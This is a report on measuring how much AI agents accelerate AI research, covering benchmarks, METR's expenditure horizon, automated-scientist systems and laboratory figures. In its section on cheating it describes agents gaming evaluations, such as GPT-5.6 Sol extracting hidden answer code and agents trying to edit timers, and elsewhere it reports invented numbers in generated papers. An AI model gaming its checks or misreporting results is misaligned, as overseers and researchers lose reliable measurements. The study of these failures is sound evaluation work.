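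Neither figure shows that AI reviews worse than people do. Some of the bugs in the first test were found only after the code had been merged, so human reviewers had missed them. An AI that catches four-fifths of such bugs might well do better than a tired colleague with twice the usual number of pull requests to review. But both tests leave out bugs that no human ever found, and an AI reviewer may overlook the same mistakes that a similar model made in writing the code.

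The realistic alternative is often no review. In popular open-source projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents, though a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI closed without explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than core members' did. We would expect the opposite if reviewers were saving their attention for the riskiest changes.

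When people do review AI-written code, it may take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that humans went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code, based on an analysis of 278,790 review conversations. He et al. found no such increase at their company, where reviewers wrote more comments on AI-authored changes but did not ask for more revisions.

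Smaller changes should help both human and AI reviewers, but pull requests at that company nearly doubled in size. Automatic tests can check any amount of code without tiring reviewers, although they check only the behaviour that someone thought to specify. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that the later stages are slow partly because companies designed them before AI. Companies could move people from writing code to merging, releasing and maintaining it, and use AI to cut the paperwork around approvals. These changes would probably let a company ship much more of what its agents write. But besides finding faults, review is also how a second person comes to know the code.

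### When nobody has read the code

That knowledge seems to be fading in AI research itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined leading open-source AI projects and found that they produced more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. Comments per line would also fall if AI used more lines for the same function, so the decline in attention may be smaller than it looks. But the paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

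Better AI reviewers would not restore that understanding and might speed up its loss, since people have less reason to read code that has already passed a check. The paper therefore proposes that independent auditors pick a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, work on that contribution would stop until someone could.

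The auditors would only sample contributions, so auditing would take far less time than reviewing every line. Under the proposal, one person could understand the design and another the results, as long as together they cover everything important. No laboratory has published a trial of such audits, so we don't know how much of the time saved by using agents would go into learning what they did.

### From software to reliable findings

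A research team also works in stages, from an idea to an experiment, a result, and finally a finding others can build on. Counts such as Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code measure an early stage. The percentages from GitHub don't apply to research, but the reason for the shrinkage does, because running more experiments doesn't by itself give anyone more time to judge them.

That judgement can even get harder when experiments become easy to run. Suppose a researcher tests 100 ideas, of which 10 are right. Her experiments detect 80% of the right ideas and wrongly support 5% of the others, so she gets 8 true results and 4.5 false ones on average. Agents then let her test 900 more ideas, but she had already tested the most promising ones, so only 1% of the new ones are right. She now has about 64 positive results, of which about 15 are true. With ten times as many experiments, she has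 about five times as many positive results to check but slightly less than twice as many true ones.

Agents can help with the checking too, because repeating an experiment is the kind of well-specified task they do well. If they repeat all 64 experiments independently, about 12 of the true results and 2 or 3 of the false ones will pass again, which leaves a much shorter list. But repetition removes only errors due to chance. If the agent deleted duplicate documents from the test data as well as the training data, as in the example at the start, every run with the same script will repeat the mistake.

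Undetected errors are probably more dangerous in research than in software, because a broken program often crashes or draws complaints from users, while a flawed experiment can produce a plausible chart that the team may spend months building on. A company can also sell software that none of its staff fully understands, but a researcher who can't explain how she got a result has little basis for telling others to rely on it.

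Other drawbacks of AI-written code matter less in research. Many experiments need a script that runs once, so it makes little difference if the code is long-winded or hard to change. Most research code also doesn't have to satisfy the maintainers of a ten-year-old project. Agents may therefore save more time in getting to a first result than they do in commercial software development. The exceptions are the shared programs that train and test models, because an unnoticed fault in one can affect every experiment that uses it.

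## Agents compared with human experts on the same research task

Researchers can also test an agent by giving it the same research task as a human expert and comparing the results. The agent works alone, so the comparison shows what it can achieve in a given time or for a given amount of money. It doesn't show how much time the agent would save a researcher, because that also depends on how long she needs to brief it and check its work. If briefing and checking take half an hour, an agent that gets only 80% of the way to an expert's result may save her most of a day, while even one that beats the expert may save her nothing if she needs a day to find out whether its result is real.

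These comparisons are easier to run than trials that measure human working time, because researchers can collect the human results once and test each new model against them.

### RE-Bench in 2024

METR published the best-known comparison of this kind, *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024), in November 2024. It includes 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts at seven machine-learning engineering tasks, called environments. Each environment gives the expert or agent working code and a goal with a numerical score.

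The goal in the Optimise LLM Foundry environment is to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The original script takes 300 seconds and a human reference solution takes 94, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). METR's 2026 pilot with Claude Fable 5 used a task of the same kind.

The environments measure different things, so Wijk and colleagues put every result on a common scale:

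normalized score = (*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*ᵣ − *s*₀)

Here *s* is the result, *s*₀ is the starting code's result and *s*ᵣ is the reference solution's result. The starting code scores 0, the reference solution scores 1, and anything better than the reference solution scores above 1. If *s* is the logarithm of the running time, each halving of the time raises the score by the same amount, and a script that takes 168 seconds scores 0.5.

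An agent could split its time budget into several short runs, and METR counted the best one. Two hours, for example, allowed four half-hour runs that each started from scratch. For the 32-hour comparison, METR likewise took the best of several eight-hour human attempts. Repeating a run helps when success is partly luck. If one run in five finds a good solution, four runs find at least one 59% of the time, and sixteen runs 97% of the time. But if the solution needs an idea that no run would come up with, extra runs don't help.

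With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored about twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. This is probably because an agent reads unfamiliar code in minutes, while a person spends much of the first two hours reading it but then builds on what they have learned.

The fourfold lead is smaller than it sounds because scores measure improvement over the starting code, and people have improved it little after two hours. If the experts had scored 0.1 and the agents 0.4, the agents would have scored four times as high but still been less than halfway to the reference solution. Picking the best run also requires an automatic score. Without one, somebody would have to compare sixteen results by hand, which could easily take longer than doing the task.

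### RE-Bench scores in 2026

Agents have since passed the human reference solutions on average. Google DeepMind reported an average normalized score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On Optimise LLM Foundry, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time to 47 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for the human reference solution. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline, but on the logarithmic scale it would be a score of about 1.6. The 1.27 average was still too low to trigger the company's alert for models that could speed up AI research.

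Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses METR's published records to give the share of runs that passed a fixed threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, passed in 9% of runs, o3 in 19%, GPT-5 in 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. The trend is uneven, as we would expect with only seven environments. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex passed less often than the older GPT-5.

A result of 97% leaves little room to distinguish the strongest models on this test. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had also reached the top of the scale on most of the company's own tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives this as the reason Anthropic's risk report relied mainly on a staff survey.

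Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card (July 2026) has no new RE-Bench result, but it reports scores on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 66.9%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 63.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore still has plenty of room to improve on MLE-Bench, even though it beats the human reference on RE-Bench.

A single score also doesn't show the effect of the budget, which determined whether agents or human experts did better in 2024. In a note on measures of model ability, METR (2026) discusses two ways to include the budget. One is to report an agent's score at a budget so high that more money no longer raises the score, but some agents may never reach that point. The other is to report how much an agent must spend to reach a chosen score, which gives no number for an agent that can't reach that score.

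### The budget at which humans become the better buy

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which compares an agent's whole curve of results with that of human experts. It is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. With less money than that, the agent achieves more, and with more money, the humans do. If *A*(*x*) is the percentage improvement an agent achieves for *x* dollars, and each 1% costs *c* dollars in human work, the horizon is the *x* at which

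*A*(*x*) = *x* / *c*

METR compared agents with human experts on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. In a history of the contest, METR (2026) counts 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. In the process, contributors invented Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights that developers later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

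To estimate *c*, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that together improved the speed by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each contribution from the code and discussions, then raised those estimates by 58% to match the contributors' own figures. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, which METR priced at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500. The true cost could be much higher, because one contributor had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas.

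METR then ran six models from the 78th record onwards and spent up to $10,000 on each run. Training times vary at random, and an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look faster by luck, so METR retimed each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. METR equates this with one or two human contributions.

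#### What the horizon leaves out

The horizon is the break-even point, where an agent costs as much as humans would for the same result. Suppose an agent achieves a 0.8% improvement for $500 and a 1.2% improvement for $3,000, while humans would charge $2,000 and $3,000 for the same improvements. The agent's horizon is $3,000, but stopping at $500 would be wiser because it saves $1,500. METR calls this difference the cost saving and thinks it reflects an agent's economic value better than the horizon does, but it is harder to estimate.

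The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If humans needed only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, which corresponds to an improvement of about 0.1%. If they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400, which corresponds to about 1.4%. The improvements differ because the less human work costs, the earlier humans catch up with the agent.

Agents and people also spent money differently. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 graphics processors. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR expects that a more economical setup would lower the agents' costs but not increase the largest improvement they achieved, because the agents stopped finding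 much to improve.

METR explains this with a model in which an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. It beats humans on a small budget because it finds those quickly, but a second run doesn't double the gain because the first has already found them. Earlier records in the contest included work by other AI systems, which may have shortened the measured horizons by using up some of these improvements.

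METR also started some runs from a much older record, from November 2024, but the models had already learned about later records in training. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". METR left those runs out of its results and found no sign that any model had learned about the records after the 78th.

The newest models could do much better. The Decoder notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and more models have come out since.

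### How good the agents' ideas were

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the agents' changes the project would accept. The maintainer estimated that about 70% of the ideas were good enough, but these accounted for only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its training data, which the agent found by measuring where each training step lost time. Some changes would have worked only in this contest, such as one that froze part of the network as soon as the model came within 0.001 of the target quality.

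The maintainer described the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings. Changes like these make one program faster but teach researchers little that they can use in other models. For a team that wants findings to build on, and not just a faster program, a 1% gain from adjusting settings is worth less than the same gain from a new method.

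The contest's history also suggests that people underrate simple ideas. METR classified every record by how obvious its idea was. The shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, while the deeper ones sped it up by a further factor of only about 1.5. However, many of the simple improvements came early, when contributors could still copy techniques from published research.

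Four of the 77 records credit an AI system together with a person, and none of the four involved a deep idea. METR doesn't take this as strong evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, because recent human records look similar. We also don't know how much the human partners contributed or how many failed attempts preceded these records. One of the systems did find that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

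### Why another task shows a gain of 52 times

Anthropic reports very different results on a similar task. It asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while the code still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

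The main difference is the starting code. Dozens of people had spent two years removing waste from the speedrun's program before METR's agents began, while Anthropic's code evidently still had a lot of waste. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on the starting code and doesn't predict how much faster real training would become. It considers comparisons between models, and between models and the human, more informative.

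However, the human comparison covers only one working day. A person who kept multiplying their result by 4 each day would reach 52 in two or three days. It would probably take much longer, because the easy gains come first, but Anthropic has not published any longer human attempts. It also hasn't said what the agent's runs cost, so we can't calculate an expenditure horizon for this task.

A test on AI safety research suggests that agents can also outperform human experts on larger budgets. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power.

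If the humans worked 40 hours each, their time would cost $12,000 at METR's rate. The two budgets would then be similar, but the agents closed about four times as much of the gap. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents were much better at raising the score than at finding a method that works elsewhere. The speedrun's maintainer said something similar about the agents used there.

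Redwood Research estimates that AI costs about 3% as much as a human on tasks of the length that models complete half the time. This is compatible with METR's finding that agents soon become more expensive than people, because the tasks differ. The tasks in Redwood's estimate have a defined end, where the agent can stop. On the speedrun, the agents paid for many experiments and kept spending after they had found most of what they could. Agents can therefore be very cheap for work they are able to do, but spending more on them still doesn't greatly expand what they can do.

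### How cheating changes a measurement

An agent working towards an automatic score may raise the score without doing the task. METR (2026) saw this in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids, and it detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the agent extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

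| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The three estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although the agent's behaviour is the same in all of them. The longest tasks strongly influence the result, and leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of those tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

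A researcher can't use a result obtained by cheating, so for her it makes most sense to count cheating as failure. But the low figure this gives could underestimate what the model can do, because an agent that took a forbidden shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

After agents tried to cheat on early versions of the speedrun, METR made cheating harder. It put the timer and the quality check in files that the agents couldn't edit, and had the program confirm, before the clock started, that the model was untrained. The agents also had to submit the model's raw predictions so that METR's own code could calculate the model's quality. Someone has to design and build each of these precautions. In everyday research, where each task is new, the supervisor has to check the work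 herself instead.

### Why scores and real help differ

Cheating is only one reason a high benchmark score may not mean that an agent helps researchers much. A benchmark also gives the agent a clear goal and a way to measure progress, so the agent doesn't have to choose a question or decide what would count as an answer. METR notes that many parts of AI research have no existing number to maximize. Systems that write whole papers have the same problem, because no automatic score can measure whether a paper is right and worth reading.

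Human experts may also perform worse on a benchmark than they would in their own research. On RE-Bench, they had eight hours to work with code they had not written. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial knew their projects far better, and AI slowed them down. Human contributors to the speedrun also knew their program well, which may help explain why the agents did so much worse there than on Anthropic's task.

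Other features of these tests make agents look less useful than they are. Automatic scoring can reject correct work, and the software around a model can limit its performance. Both happened on CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the benchmark's usual software, especially after people corrected some grading errors by hand. Princeton HAL then declared the benchmark solved.

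An agent working alone also has nobody to stop it when it pursues an unproductive approach. On the speedrun, a contributor might have told GPT-5.5 after 50 variants to stop adjusting the settings and look for a new method. That would take a minute and could save thousands of dollars in experiments. METR expects people who use agents sensibly to get more from each dollar than people or agents working alone, although its early-2025 trial shows that people don't always manage this.

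Some evidence from Anthropic suggests how such a pair could do better. Its staff picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and had Claude models suggest the next step. A separate Claude model with access to the session's outcome rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

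A researcher who knew when to rely on the model would therefore make better choices than either would alone. But Anthropic chose the moments with hindsight, and the researcher would have to recognise them as they happened.

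## Automated-scientist systems and the human work they still need

An automated-scientist system proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes up the result as a paper. This includes work that benchmarks leave out, such as choosing what to test. These systems can write a paper for a few dollars, so the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of the field, recommends judging them partly by how much hidden human scientific work went into the result. For a researcher's productivity, the useful figure is the skilled human time spent on each result that experts accept.

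Suppose people spend *S* hours preparing a system that then produces *n* results. They spend *c* hours judging each one and accept a share *q*. The human time per accepted result is

*H* = (*S* + *c*·*n*) / (*q*·*n*) = *S*/(*q*·*n*) + *c*/*q*

The first term shrinks as the system produces more results, but the second doesn't. If judging a paper takes eight hours and one paper in ten is good, reviewers spend an average of 80 hours for each good paper they find, no matter how little it costs to generate the papers.

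### Sakana AI's AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, introduced its first system in *The AI Scientist* (2024) and put the cost at about $15 a paper. The user supplies a research goal, some sample ideas and working code for an experiment in a set format. A language model proposes more ideas, searches a database of papers for similar work, edits the code, runs it and writes a paper. An AI reviewer then assesses the paper.

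The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), does not need the user's code. It works in four stages. It first builds a simple working experiment, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally changes or removes parts of the method to see which matter. At each stage it writes several versions of the code in parallel, tries to repair those that crash, and has a language model pick the best one for the next stage.

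The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop received 43 submissions, and its reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand.

People selected the papers but did not edit them. The system generated about forty ideas, and the team picked three. Half of the forty came after the team changed the system's instructions to ask for real-world applications. The team then ran the system several times on each chosen idea and submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that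 would pass review, not how often it would. The one-in-three success rate therefore applies to papers chosen through two rounds of expert selection, first of ideas and then of manuscripts. The success rate *q* for everything the system wrote was probably lower.

The standard for acceptance was also fairly low, since workshops typically accept 60% to 80% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% at the main conferences. The team thought none of the three papers was good enough for a main conference. In the code behind the successful paper, it found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could make the results unreliable. The reviewers' main criticisms were that the paper needed a clearer justification and broader experiments. A fault in the data is hard to notice from the paper alone, so a full check takes longer than a normal review.

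### An independent test of the first version

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version of the AI Scientist on a topic they knew well, reducing the energy use of recommender systems (software that suggests films or products). They ran it with GPT-4o and gave it two sample ideas, and it generated ten more.

The system labelled all twelve ideas as novel, including micro-batching, which is an established training technique, and one of the sample ideas, which already had papers under the same name. Beel and colleagues blame the novelty check, which matches keywords without analysing what earlier papers found. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix.

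The other seven experiments led to seven manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to compare several values of a setting, but the system kept the setting at 2 throughout. It also failed to rerun the standard method it was comparing against, and reported an improvement that the new method, by design, can't produce. A reader who didn't know the method might well have believed the reported improvement.

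The seven manuscripts cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and took 25 hours of human work, mainly by an undergraduate. He spent 15 hours writing the experiment code that the system needs, and the rest of the time went to sample ideas and to reviewing and refining the output. That is about 3.5 hours per manuscript, not counting five hours of installation. Beel and colleagues estimate that a person would need 10 to 40 hours to write a paper of similar quality, depending on experience, which makes the system roughly 3 to 11 times as fast.

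But they also thought that reputable conferences and journals would probably reject all seven. The 25 hours therefore produced no acceptable result, and the speedup applies only to papers below that standard. The system's own reviewer could not have saved much of the checking, because it rejected nine of ten human-written papers as well as all seven manuscripts. The nine included four of the five that human reviewers had accepted.

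### Two research questions, judged by people who had already studied them

GPT-4o is much weaker than the models of 2026, so the test by Beel and colleagues is of limited use for judging current agents. Peer review is also an unreliable test of them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that when NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many cheap papers and report only those that reviewers accept.

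Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. They then asked researchers who had written that paper, and had spent months on the same question, to review what the agent wrote.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other is about building an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for GPUs, and web access.

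The agents managed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented processors that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers.

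| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

#### What was wrong with the papers

Both agents gave up promising ideas on weak evidence. The agent working on the alarm tested a few signals from inside the model, mostly on artificially altered data, and dropped all its early approaches within fourteen hours. It then concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. The alarm it proposed instead closely resembled published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real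 ones.

The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. It studied five personality traits that it seemed to have picked by hand. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and measured the trait by counting typical words, which the reviewer thought might be circular.

Each agent could ask an AI reviewer for criticism, and over fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until little of interest remained. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

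Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. The agents reported their failures, and each paper contained one or two minor findings that interested the reviewers.

#### How much help the agents had

The original authors wrote the questions and helped set the budgets, without hinting at a solution. The team did two trial runs and improved the agents' software and instructions. During the main runs, the team intervened three times: it fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Reviewing in this depth takes an expert days, and a researcher who delegated a whole project this way would have spent those days for only a few minor findings.

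However, nobody advised the agents on the research itself. As on the speedrun, a supervisor might have helped a lot by spending a few minutes telling the agents, for example, to use real data and keep their other hypotheses open.

#### The run with a second model

To find out whether the failures came from one model or its software, the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed, a clear improvement on the first attempt. But its experiments were again too small to settle anything, and it again made no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, using up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little for larger experiments or writing.

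This makes it less likely that Claude or its software was the cause, but it was only one more run, on one of the same questions. The reviewers in the main study also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. They published the reviews, and the agent's logs for one of the two papers, so that others can check. They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

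### Ten alignment failures with an automatic score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports far better results for agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. This Anthropic study covered ten known faults in language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train it out of a small open model.

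An agent wrote a short paper describing its training method before it had any results. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where the other agents could build on it.

#### How the scoring worked

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect result that a method closes. For example, going from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. RE-Bench normalizes scores in a similar way, but uses a human reference solution instead of a perfect result. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores on those benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 40%, while the ordinary average is 57%.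 A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

The program also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Finally, Chen and colleagues tested the methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen and with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation.

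The agents' top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten faults. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the Petri audits. But the check on general ability was loose, since a test score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points to disqualify a method. Instruction-following scores dropped in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

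#### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The team coded each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

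Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best. This also favours the agents, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, as often happens with unrevised first drafts. Researchers at the leading laboratories might also have had better ideas, or more time and reason to develop them.

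Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $960 excludes the graphics processors and the human work of setting up the problem.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and found similar results. The agents may still have benefited from human ideas in both cases, because every agent began with a survey of published research, most of it by people.

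#### The work of setting up the problem

People had to choose the ten faults, find several benchmarks for each, and pick models with enough room for improvement. For every candidate benchmark, they read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the answers were correct, that the benchmark differed from the others, and that it provoked the intended behaviour. Each fault needed four to six benchmarks, including the unseen one. If people inspected each benchmark separately, they read 2,000 to 3,000 examples and responses in total. They also had to design the rules against cheating and keep the test data out of the agents' reach.

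The choice of benchmarks had a large effect. When a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads), its best method closed 71% of the gap. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 12% on another, so it had raised the score on one test without fixing the underlying vulnerability. Much of the skilled work behind the agents' success therefore went into designing the score before they started.

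### How cheaply someone can check a result

One of these 2026 studies had successful results and the other didn't, most likely because of how long it took to check the agents' work. Both studies relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain the results. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a program could score each attempt without using anyone's time, so the agents could fail many times and learn from each failure whether they were getting closer. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an expert needed days to reach a sound verdict, so the agents worked without one until the end.

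An invented example shows how much time an automatic score can save. Suppose an agent makes 150 attempts, of which three are good, and an expert needs eight hours to judge each attempt. Judging them all takes 1,200 hours, or 400 hours per good result. If people instead spend 60 hours building a score that reliably picks out the three good ones, and then 24 hours checking only those, the total is 84 hours, or 28 per good result.

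The two studies also set different standards. Chen and colleagues asked for methods that work, while a NeurIPS reviewer also expects a new idea. Of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, which came from published research. A reviewer might well have rejected some of those methods as too close to earlier work, even though they reduced sycophancy. Research that needs a new idea may be both harder for agents to do and harder to check, and these studies can't separate the two effects.

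Experts can sometimes turn an open-ended question into one with a score to improve. For the accuracy alarm, they could have chosen real datasets, a measure of success and the earlier methods to beat. That would have given the agent a score and kept it from relying on artificial data. But part of the question was why the alarm should work for this type of model in particular, and no score would have settled that.

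A reliable AI reviewer would reduce the checking in all these cases. The reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues correctly rejected the agents' two papers, but both were bad, so the study can't show whether it would have recognised a good one. The reviewer that Beel and colleagues tested rejected almost everything.

Automatic scores can also be wrong. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) examines 193 questions from a biology benchmark for AI scientists. A reference statistic could settle only 22 of them from the data supplied. For four of those 22, the original data did not support the official answer, so an agent that analysed them correctly would lose marks.

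Raising even a sound score may stop helping after a point. Chen and colleagues used Petri to test for deception in methods from different places in the ranking, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The winner was no safer in conversation than the method near the middle, although only four methods were tested for deception.

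Misjudging results could be dangerous in alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when work is hard to supervise, people and agents may miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to faults that researchers already know how to measure. A fault that nobody has noticed yet has no benchmark, so agents would have nothing to improve until a person found the fault and built a test for it.

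## Research tasks delegated inside the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have also started to publish figures on the work that their own researchers hand to agents. These tasks are closer to everyday research than a benchmark is, because somebody at the company wanted each result. They are harder to grade, because many have no automatic score and nobody does the same task by hand for comparison. Both companies used AI to grade them.

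### How often agents at OpenAI succeed alone

In November 2026, OpenAI reported an autonomous success rate, the share of delegated tasks that agents complete without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't mean that agents can do nearly half of a researcher's job.

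The rate varies a lot with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report with two from iXBT, for answering questions and building environments.

| Kind of task | Autonomous success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models and serve them to users | 25% |

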